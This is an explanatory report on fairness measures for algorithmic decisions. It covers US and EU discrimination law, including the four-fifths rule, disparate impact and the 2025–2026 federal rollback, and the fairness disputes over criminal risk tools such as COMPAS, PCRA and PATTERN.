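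For the imaginary lender, we can use the difference principle to choose a cut-off once we know how much a default hurts the borrower, and any of the three fairness measures may happen to hold at that cut-off. Suppose group B is the worst-off group, a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, and a default harms the borrower by c. The strictest, middle and loosest cut-offs are then worth 24 − 5c, 32 − 15c and 35 − 23c to group B. If c is below 0.375, the loosest cut-off is best, and it satisfies demographic parity. Between 0.375 and 0.8, the middle cut-off is best, and it satisfies equalized odds. Above 0.8, the strictest is best, and it satisfies predictive parity. Equal false positive rates, which Buijsman suggests as a starting point for lending, are therefore best for group B only in the middle range.

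Buijsman acknowledges that decision-makers often don't know such costs, especially in the long run, and that no single measure of welfare works for every decision. He also stresses that other theories of justice would lead to other priorities. Even within Rawls's theory, the priorities depend heavily on how one classifies the decision. Buijsman treats healthcare under the difference principle but admits that one could see health as a precondition for equal opportunity, which would favour parity between groups. A similar argument could be made for some loans. A mortgage may be an ordinary good, but a loan to start a business or pay for a degree also helps people reach the positions that Rawls wanted to keep open to everyone.

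## What does a long history of discrimination law settle?

A judge deciding a case can't leave the lender's choice of cut-off open, as philosophers can. US law has restricted discrimination in jobs since 1964 and in lending since the 1970s, but it has mostly produced a procedure for challenging and defending decisions rather than a fairness measure. Only a set of 1978 guidelines for employers comes close to a formula.

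A formula such as demographic parity doesn't specify which groups to compare, for which decision, or how large a gap matters. Discrimination law settles many of these questions and adds rules about who must prove what. The table shows how for US employment, where the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces.

| What the law supplies | In US employment | Role |
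|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes | Race, colour, religion, sex and national origin; other statutes add age and disability | Input to a measure |
| Decision to examine | A particular practice, such as a hiring test | Input to a measure |
| Comparison group | Usually the group with the highest selection rate | Part of a measure |
| Gap that needs explaining | A ratio below four-fifths, or a statistically significant difference | Part of a measure |
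| Accepted justification | The practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity | Legal test, applied after measuring |
| Burden of proof | Moves from the worker to the employer and back | Procedure |
| Who rules on disputes | The EEOC investigates and the courts decide | Procedure |

None of these is a fairness measure by itself. A measure also needs a rate to compare, and Title VII doesn't name one.

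Legislatures decide separately for each statute which characteristics to protect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gives examples in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* (2026). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers religion, but Title VI, which applies to programmes that receive federal money, does not. The federal law against age discrimination at work protects only people aged 40 and over. A developer could not work out a list of protected characteristics from data or a theory of fairness.

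### Intent and effects

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, and the person who sues must prove a discriminatory motive. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, whatever the motive.

The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black applicants and employees more often, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read Title VII as addressing the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motives behind them.

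A disparate-impact case under Title VII now has three stages, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that would serve the employer equally well with a smaller gap, which the employer refuses to adopt.

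Suppose a screening model selects 40% of men and 25% of women for interviews for a sales job. A woman it rejected could use those figures to start a case. The employer might then show that the model's scores predict sales. She could still win by presenting a second model that predicts sales just as well and selects 35% of women. The case begins with selection rates, which demographic parity compares, and then turns to how well the model predicts, but the statute does not require equal error rates at any stage.

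Courts have also had to decide which groups to compare. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the workers in an Alaskan salmon cannery were mostly nonwhite, while those in the company's other jobs were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough to support a discrimination claim, because the proper comparison was with the people qualified for the jobs. The workers also had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity and prove that it lacked a business justification. In 1991, Congress put the burden of proving business justification back on the employer.

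The Constitution offers less protection than Title VII. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law is not unconstitutional simply because it affects a greater share of one race than another. A disparate-impact claim must therefore be based on a statute. Title VII allows these claims in employment, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows them in housing. Title VII applies to police forces and courts as employers, but it does not govern how they treat suspects and defendants.

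### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, or an adverse impact ratio below 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The rule applies to employers, but the imaginary lender can use the same arithmetic. The lender approves 58 of 100 applicants in group A, and the table shows its three options for group B.

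| Approved in group B | Measure that holds | Adverse impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Predictive parity | 0.50 | Fails | 4.1 |
| 47 | Equalized odds | 0.81 | Passes | 1.6 |
| 58 | Demographic parity | 1.00 | Passes | 0 |

In effect, the rule is demographic parity with a 20% tolerance. The middle option passes by a single applicant, since 46 approvals would give a ratio of 0.79. Failing the rule does not in itself break the law, but the employer then has to justify the practice. An employer can also pass and still lose a case, because under the guidelines smaller gaps can count if they are both statistically and practically significant. Larger gaps may not count if they are based on too few people.

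A significance test asks how surprising the gap would be if both groups really had the same chance of selection. The last column of the table comes from the formula

z = (pA − pB) / √[p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB)]

where pA and pB are the selection rates, nA and nB the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for everyone together. Since the 1970s, US courts have often taken two or three standard deviations as the point where chance stops being a good explanation. With 47 approvals in group B, the gap is within that range of chance. With ten times as many applicants in each group and the same approval rates, it would be 4.9 standard deviations, although the ratio would still be 0.81.

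Neither statistical significance nor the four-fifths rule reliably shows how much a gap matters. If a bank approves 60% of 10,000 applicants in one group and 58% of 10,000 in another, the gap is statistically significant (2.9 standard deviations), but the ratio of approval rates is 0.97. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 80% of another, the approval ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, but people in the second group are four times as likely to be turned down.

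The 1978 guidelines contain a second idea of fairness, which gets much less attention. Under it, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower but the difference does not show up in job performance. This is closer to calibration within groups, because a given score on such a test would understate how well members of the lower-scoring group perform. So even this one document does not commit employers to a single measure of fairness.

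### Why not use a different cut-off for each group?

Approving 58 people in each group could still get the lender into legal trouble. If it had to lower the cut-off for group B to do so, it would refuse some people in A while lending to people in B with the same score, which is disparate treatment on its face. At most one of the three options for group B can use the same cut-off as group A, so at least two require the lender to look at an applicant's group before deciding.

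In 1991, the US Congress forbade employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Hardt and colleagues' method for achieving equalized odds adjusts the decision rule separately for each group, so a US employer could hardly use it on a hiring test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law on discrimination in lending, likewise forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race or sex.

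Changing the test for everyone can be risky as well. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. But the Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who compares several models before using any of them looks more like an employer designing a test than like New Haven.

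The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, takes a much stricter view. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), it argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That view is hard to reconcile with Title VII, under which an employer can lose a case for refusing an equally effective practice that produces a smaller gap between groups.

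### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must show that there was none. EU law has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule, so how large a disadvantage must be to count as "particular" depends on the case.

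The *Seymour-Smith* judgment (1999) shows how loosely the EU's Court of Justice treats statistical gaps. A British rule allowed workers to claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court thought this difference did not look considerable, but added that a smaller gap could count as evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period.

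Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed EU case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They concluded that courts rely too much on context and judgment for anyone to program the legal test into a system. They proposed that developers and courts at least share a standard piece of evidence, conditional demographic disparity. It starts from a simple comparison:

demographic disparity = the group's share of refusals − its share of approvals

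With 47 approvals, group B accounts for 53 of the lender's 95 refusals (55.8%) and 47 of its 105 approvals (44.8%), a disparity of 11 points. The conditional version compares only similar applicants, as conditional statistical parity does. Suppose that 60 applicants in A and 40 in B ask for small loans and everyone else asks for a large one. The lender approves 80% of applications for small loans and 25% of those for large loans in both groups, so A still gets 58 approvals and B still gets 47. Group B accounts for 40% of both approvals and refusals among small loans and 60% of both among large loans, so the disparity is zero in each category.

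That clears the lender only if it is fair to hold loan size constant. If the lender's staff steered people in group B towards large loans, the conditional figures would hide the steering. Wachter and her co-authors leave that judgment to the courts. The numbers in this example are the same as for equalized odds, with loan size in place of repayment. Mathematically, the two tests differ only in what they hold constant.

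### Can a formula stand in for the law?

Passing or failing a fairness measure does not determine whether an algorithm is lawful. If the lender approves 29 applicants in group B, its approval-rate ratio is 0.50, but it might defend the gap by showing that the loans are equally safe. Approving 58 would achieve demographic parity, but the lender may be liable if it used a lower cut-off for group B.

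In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all the black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result, though it favoured black candidates, was no defence, because Title VII protects individuals and those who failed the test had lost their chance of promotion. An auditor who looked only at the final promotion rates would have missed the violation.

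Researchers are partly responsible for the mismatch. Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, in *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, cite the criticism that researchers developed most fairness measures in isolation from policy and without seriously engaging with legal and political theory. They add that policymakers, regulators and scientific experts have not provided a universal standard.

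Recent AI rules still leave open which fairness measure to use or what result is acceptable. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness*, point out that the EU AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness. It will require providers of high-risk systems to document how well those systems perform for specific groups, but a provider could report overall accuracy, false positive rates or another measure. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools are more specific. They require an independent audit that reports each group's selection rate, or a similar rate for scores, and its ratio to the highest group's rate. But they set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit requirement.

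### The federal withdrawal

Even the parts of US law that looked most secure have been challenged since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), it directs all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending investigations, lawsuits and settlements that rely on disparate-impact claims.

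In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to stop investigating disparate-impact charges by the end of the month, the National Law Review reports. Staff were to close nearly all pending charges based solely on that theory and tell the workers they could sue on their own. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.

In April 2026, a new federal credit rule extended the withdrawal to lending. On 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's approach to disparate impact unconstitutional, and three days later it issued a similar opinion on credit law. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the reports in which employers and other organizations disclose the race and sex of their workforce. If it abolishes them, outsiders will find it harder to calculate any group measure.

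The FTC followed on 7 August, saying that it will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context and that its general power over unfair practices does not cover discrimination at all. It will still bring disparate-treatment claims under credit law. It had previously brought disparate-impact claims in credit cases, and since 2022 it had also argued in several cases, mostly against car dealers, that discrimination could be an "unfair" business practice.

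### The argument over disparate impact

The agencies' main argument is that almost every job requirement or business practice affects some group more than another, so a company that wants to be safe from lawsuits has to adjust its numbers by race. They say the government cannot order racial discrimination directly, so it cannot push employers into it either. The FTC adds that disparate-treatment law already catches hidden intent, because judges have long experience of seeing through excuses. It also lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect" statistical methods and criticizes inferring people's race from their surnames and addresses when no racial data exist.

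The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer would just need to show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related by default. The employer would no longer have to justify a gap in selection rates with real evidence. Instead, the gap could suggest a discriminatory motive, much as Hedden allows that a failed measure can be evidence of unfairness. The workers in *Griggs* would probably have lost under this standard, since they were challenging a general intelligence test.

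Critics reply that the administration misdescribes the law. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) stresses that a statistical gap violates Title VII only if the practice behind it is unjustified. It gives the example of an employer that rejects people with poor credit histories for jobs unrelated to credit. The practice may exclude women and people of colour more often, but dropping it would help anyone who once fell behind on a student loan.

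The critics are right that the executive order misdescribes the law. It calls disparate impact a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, but the statute requires workers to tie the gap to a particular practice and lets the employer justify that practice. The worry about incentives is stronger. New Haven threw out an exam because of the racial pattern in the results, and a cautious employer may find it cheaper to adjust its numbers than to prove business necessity. The Supreme Court shared some of this concern in 2015, when it accepted disparate-impact claims in housing but warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. But that is a reason to give employers a fair chance to justify their practices, which the three-stage test already does in principle.

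### What still applies

Executive orders and Justice Department opinions bind federal agencies, but they do not repeal statutes. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the June opinion leaves Title VII in place, along with disparate-impact claims brought by private parties or under state law. Courts still have to apply the statute and Supreme Court precedent, and the National Women's Law Center warns that employers who follow the opinion do so at their own risk.

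In practice the risk has fallen, because a worker who sues alone has to find the data and pay for the analysis. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* that employers may be tempted to cut back on four-fifths calculations and studies of whether their tests predict job performance.

States can be stricter than the federal government. From January 2026, Illinois's amended Human Rights Act prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups. The FTC says its policy statement does not override state or local law. But the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* points out that the executive order also calls for the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides such laws. The question may therefore end up in court.

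The EEOC may soon rescind the 1978 guidelines. It has sent a plan to do so to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC says this would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review. Title VII's three-stage test would also remain, but the EEOC would no longer have an official rule of thumb for how large a gap needs explaining.

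## Has criminal justice settled on a measure?

Prison and probation agencies have used statistics to predict reoffending for nearly a century. The people who build and evaluate risk scores now mostly apply one standard of fairness, which they borrowed from research on educational and employment tests. Congress has written a version of it into the law on federal prisons. But the score those prisons use doesn't meet the standard, and in the best-known cases, courts have not come close to choosing a formula.

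### What the scores predict

A risk assessment estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, which in practice usually means how likely the police are to arrest that person again within a set period. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that started the best-known dispute over these tools, describes officials using them at every stage of a case, from setting bond onward. Much of the US debate concerns three tools, none of which uses race as an input.

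| Tool | Who uses it | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now equivant) | Courts and corrections agencies across the US | In Broward County, Florida, mainly release before trial |
| Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) | Federal probation officers | How closely to supervise people and which services to offer them |
| PATTERN | Federal Bureau of Prisons | How fast prisoners earn credits towards early release or transfer |

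The harm from an error depends on the decision. A defendant whom COMPAS wrongly labels high risk may wait for trial in jail, while the same mistake on the PCRA brings closer supervision and perhaps a place in drug treatment.

### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and searched public records for new arrests, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They matched records by name and date of birth, with errors in about 4% of a sample of 400 cases. The main comparison covers 7,214 people. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

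| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Higher-risk label | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Higher-risk label, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low-risk label, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk label (precision) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
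| New arrest, among those with a low-risk label | 35.0% | 28.8% |

ProPublica's claim of racial bias rested largely on the false positive rate, which was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The rate was three times as high when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk.

Northpointe analysed the same data, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion. The company relied on predictive parity, finding that a higher-risk label was right about as often for black defendants as for white ones. It argued that a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether he will reoffend, so the useful figure is how often people with that score reoffend. By that measure, COMPAS if anything slightly understated the risk of black defendants.

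Both sets of figures are correct, and with these base rates one largely follows from the other. If COMPAS had been as precise for white defendants as for black defendants and had caught the same share of reoffenders in each group, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27.5% by Chouldechova's identity. That is still 17 points below the rate for black defendants, compared with an actual gap of 21 points.

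ProPublica also ran a regression comparing defendants of similar age, sex and criminal record who had the same outcome later, and found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. Northpointe instead tested whether outcomes differed by race among defendants with the same score. Hamilton (2019) studied how the two sides argued and counts their choices of error rate and accuracy measure among their "discursive strategies".

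### What the reanalyses changed

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica left out people with no new arrest unless it had followed them for two years, but mistakenly did not apply the same cut-off to people who had been arrested again. Reoffenders therefore made up about 45% of the dataset, when the true two-year rate was about 36%.

The mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Correcting it does lower precision, to about 54% for black defendants and 50% for white defendants if the surplus reoffenders had the same mix of races and labels as the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but COMPAS looks less reliable for both groups.

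ProPublica's regression is more doubtful. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to work out parts of the secret COMPAS formula from public data. The reconstruction suggests that scores do not fall linearly with age, and that once an analyst allows for this, they need not depend on race. It also suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. Such an error can add years to a person's imprisonment without noticeably changing any group average.

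Secrecy makes such questions harder to settle. A 2018 article in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of these record a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. Another gap was the focus on black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) examined Hispanic defendants and reported evidence of disparate impact on them too.

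### The standard that evaluators apply

Northpointe's defence resembles a much older method that psychologists use to check whether an admissions test predicts grades equally well for different groups. Chouldechova notes that psychology has widely accepted standards for deciding whether a test is free of predictive bias, and that researchers have applied them to both COMPAS and the PCRA.

An evaluator first checks how strongly the score predicts reoffending in each group. The usual statistic is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Equal AUCs are not enough, because the same score can still mean different things in different groups. Adding five points to every black defendant's score, for example, would not change the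 AUC in any group.

The evaluator therefore also checks whether the same score goes with the same rate of reoffending, using a regression such as

log odds of a new arrest = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group)

where "group" is 1 for black people and 0 for white people. If c and d are both zero, race tells the evaluator nothing about the chance of a new arrest that the score doesn't already tell. If d is zero and c is negative, black people reoffend less often than white people with the same score, so the tool overpredicts their risk relative to white people's. A nonzero d means that the size of the discrepancy, measured in log odds, changes along the scale. The test is close to calibration within groups, except that a score of 40 points need not mean a 40% chance of anything, as long as it means the same chance for everyone.

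Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, applied this method to the PCRA. Lowenkamp worked for the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which had developed the tool. The researchers started with 48,475 people under federal supervision and paired black people with white people of the same age, sex and type of offence. They followed the resulting sample of 33,074 for at least a year.

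| PCRA category | Any new arrest, black | Any new arrest, white | Violent arrest, black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

The tool's AUC for violent arrests was 0.72 for black people and 0.75 for white people, and adding race to the regression hardly improved its predictions. Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded there was little evidence of test bias. The main exception was that the tool modestly overestimated the risk of violent arrest for white people.

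Black people still had higher scores on average, 7.4 against 6.2 on an 18-point scale, and criminal history accounted for two-thirds of the difference. Test-bias researchers do not treat a difference in averages as bias, since it may reflect a real difference in risk. But their professional standards recommend choosing the test with the smaller group difference when two tests are equally valid and cost about the same. Employment law similarly looks for a less discriminatory alternative.

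Matching made the two groups more alike than they really are. In the unmatched sample, the gap in average scores was 1.9 points instead of 1.1, and the tool overestimated both kinds of arrest for white people.

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020), in *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, later compared three ways to reduce bias, using a matched sample of 67,784 people. Letting the algorithm use race could improve calibration and reduce the gap in error rates, compared with leaving race out or removing its influence. Forbidding the use of race may therefore make a score less fair by both measures.

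### PATTERN fails the standard

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create a risk assessment system for federal prisons and review it every year. The attorney general must compare the recidivism rates of "similarly classified" prisoners from different demographic groups and reduce any unwarranted disparities "to the greatest extent possible". This is the test-bias comparison in ordinary language. The Act does not specify how large a disparity may be.

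PATTERN adds up points for up to 15 items, such as age, criminal history and completed courses. A man under 26 gets 35 points for his age alone, and the medium-risk band begins at 40. Men and women have different scales, each with separate scores for general and violent reoffending. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk on both scores. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), adds that people at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before their credits count.

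The latest published check of PATTERN is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. The overall AUCs at the last assessment were between 0.745 and 0.776, which the researchers consider strong. The next table shows how much more or less likely each group was to reoffend than white people with the same score, in percentage points over three years. A minus sign means PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk compared with white people's, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

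| | General, men | Violent, men | General, women | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9 (n.s.) |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +2.2 (n.s.) |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1 (n.s.) | −9.9 (n.s.) | −3.3 (n.s.) |

The general score overpredicts the risk of black and Hispanic people and underpredicts that of Native Americans. The overprediction for black people has been getting worse. For example, the error for black women was 6.9 points among people released a year earlier. But the violence score underpredicts the risk of black men and women, so no single adjustment in their favour would correct both scores.

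PATTERN's error rates also look similar to those of COMPAS. Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN's general score put 41% of black men and 19% of white men in the higher-risk group. Its precision, the share of men in that group who did reoffend, was 66% for black men and 72% for white men. COMPAS roughly met Northpointe's measure and failed ProPublica's, whereas PATTERN's general score disadvantages black men on both.

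The National Institute of Justice prioritizes the comparison at equal scores, which it calls the current emphasis in the field, citing Skeem and Lowenkamp. It says the disparities are its main concern about PATTERN. The Justice Department has moved the cut-offs between risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact, and is exploring whether the tool could predict convictions instead of arrests. But in January 2026, GAO still listed this revalidation as the most recent and said it was too soon to tell whether the conviction data would be usable.

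The prisoners in this study were released before PATTERN came into use, so the researchers calculated their scores afterwards from prison records. The study therefore shows how well the formula predicts, but not how the tool has worked in practice.

### What have courts decided?

Title VII's disparate-impact rules do not protect criminal defendants. The leading US case on risk scores, *State v. Loomis* (2016), was about due process.

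Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a drive-by shooting he denied taking part in. His COMPAS report rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned it when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check a secret formula, that the score described a group and not him, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. He did not bring a separate constitutional claim of discrimination.

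The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community. Reports containing COMPAS scores must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores rely on group data, and that studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

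None of this settles which rates a developer should equalize. The court came closest to the question when it allowed COMPAS to consider sex because doing so makes the predictions more accurate. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, which did not use the company's separate test for women, an estimated 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Taking sex into account can correct the scores for this difference, but the court did not require every score to be calibrated by sex, let alone by race.

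In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged the validity of five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess him. According to Law Times' *Correctional Services breaching obligations by relying on tools without confirming validity*, he argued that researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed they were valid for Indigenous prisoners.

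Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached this duty because it had known for years about concerns that the tools might be biased and kept using them without investigating. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not find that the tools were biased. Its plain-language summary, *Case in Brief* (2018), says that the authorities must show such tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. A test-bias study would be a natural way to do so, but the judgment does not prescribe a statistical test or an acceptable margin of error.

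Among men whom PATTERN's general score placed in the lower-risk group, 53% of Native Americans reoffended, compared with 26% of white men. A tool developed mostly on people from other groups may therefore underestimate a group's risk as well as overestimate it. The study included only 248 Native American women, of whom 28 had a new violent arrest, far too few to validate the violence score for them with any confidence.

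### One threshold for everyone?

A judge with a score that passes the test-bias check still needs a rule for deciding whom to detain. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues argue for a single risk threshold for all defendants, regardless of race. If a county can detain a fixed number of people and wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible, it should detain those with the highest risk. If it releases a black defendant with a 50% risk and detains a white defendant with a 30% risk to equalize error rates, it detains the same number of people but should expect 0.2 more crimes.

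They used the Broward County data to estimate the cost of three fairness constraints, assuming that the county detains 30% of defendants.

| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who would go free under a single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with the same number of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

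These estimates depend on one county's data, on arrests as a record of crime, and on the chosen detention rate. But if the scores are accurate, the direction of the effect doesn't depend on these specifics, because any departure from a single threshold means detaining some lower-risk people in place of higher-risk ones.

The scores may not be accurate, though. PATTERN uses the same cut-offs for every race, but a black man just above a cut-off on the general score is less likely to reoffend than a white man with the same number of points. The same cut-off therefore corresponds to different levels of risk for black and white men. To correct this directly, the prison bureau would have to award points or set cut-offs by race, and US courts apply their strictest scrutiny to government decisions that classify people by race.

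A calibrated score with a single threshold can also hide discrimination. Say 60% of the defendants in one group have an 80% risk of reoffending and the rest have a 30% risk. A county could ignore the information that distinguishes the higher-risk defendants from the others and give everyone in the group the average, 60%. This score is calibrated, but with a threshold of 50% the county would detain the whole group, including the 40% who should have gone free because their risk is only 30%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recognize this problem. Because of it, an evaluator needs to know what information the developer left out, as well as whether the score is calibrated.

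Supporters of equal error rates focus on people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk label adds a fixed amount to a penalty, the average difference in penalty between the two groups' non-reoffenders is that amount times the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, if the label added 30 days to a jail term, black defendants with no new arrest would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants with no new arrest.

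A single threshold does not remove this burden. A county could reduce it by raising the threshold so that it detains fewer people, which lowers the false positive rate in every group. But the ratio between the groups' rates may grow, as it did when ProPublica counted only the highest scores.

### Arrests are not crimes

All these comparisons treat arrest as evidence of reoffending. A critic quoted in Criminal Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool* objects that race greatly affects the probability of arrest, "even for people who behave identically".

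If the police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one racial group than in another, the result of a fairness test could be reversed. In the PCRA's low/moderate category, 30% of black people and 27% of white people had a new arrest, so the tool looks slightly lenient towards black people. Suppose the police had caught 60% of the black reoffenders and 50% of the white ones. Then 50% of the black people and 54% of the white people actually reoffended, and the tool was slightly harsh on black people. If the police solve fewer crimes in black neighbourhoods, arrest data can instead understate reoffending by black people relative to white people.

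Skeem and Lowenkamp respond by focusing on arrests for violence, where the police have less discretion. They cite surveys in which about 60% of robbery victims describe their attackers as black, which is consistent with arrest records. They also note that people's own reports of serious and violent offending show similar racial differences. This is good evidence about violence, but it helps much less with drug offences, because which ones the police find depends largely on where they choose to look.

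The outcome a tool predicts can matter more than the formula used to test its fairness. Researchers applied the same test to the same released prisoners and found that PATTERN's general score overpredicted the risk of black men, while its violence score underpredicted it. Counting convictions instead of arrests would exclude arrests that don't end in a conviction, but convictions also depend on prosecutors and plea bargains. Like arrests, they miss crimes that the police never solve.

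### Should courts use these tools at all?

Some critics reject the tools whatever their error rates. Skeem and Lowenkamp discuss three such critics. The legal scholar Sonja Starr objects to using employment, education and other socioeconomic factors in sentencing because they have nothing to do with blame. Another legal scholar, Bernard Harcourt, objects to using criminal history, which he calls a proxy for race. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, said in 2014 that sentences should not depend on factors a person can't change or on crimes that have not happened. A tool that satisfied all three would have very few factors left to base predictions on. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted risk assessment as an alternative to cash bail, withdrew its support for pretrial tools.

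Skeem and Lowenkamp ask in reply what would replace the tools. Judges already estimate risk by intuition, less consistently and less openly than the tools do, and sentencing guidelines already give heavy weight to criminal history. Virginia used risk assessment to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of prison without raising the crime rate. This is a strong argument for tools that help release people, provided that judges follow them. It is a weaker argument for using a score to hold someone longer, which Holder objected to.

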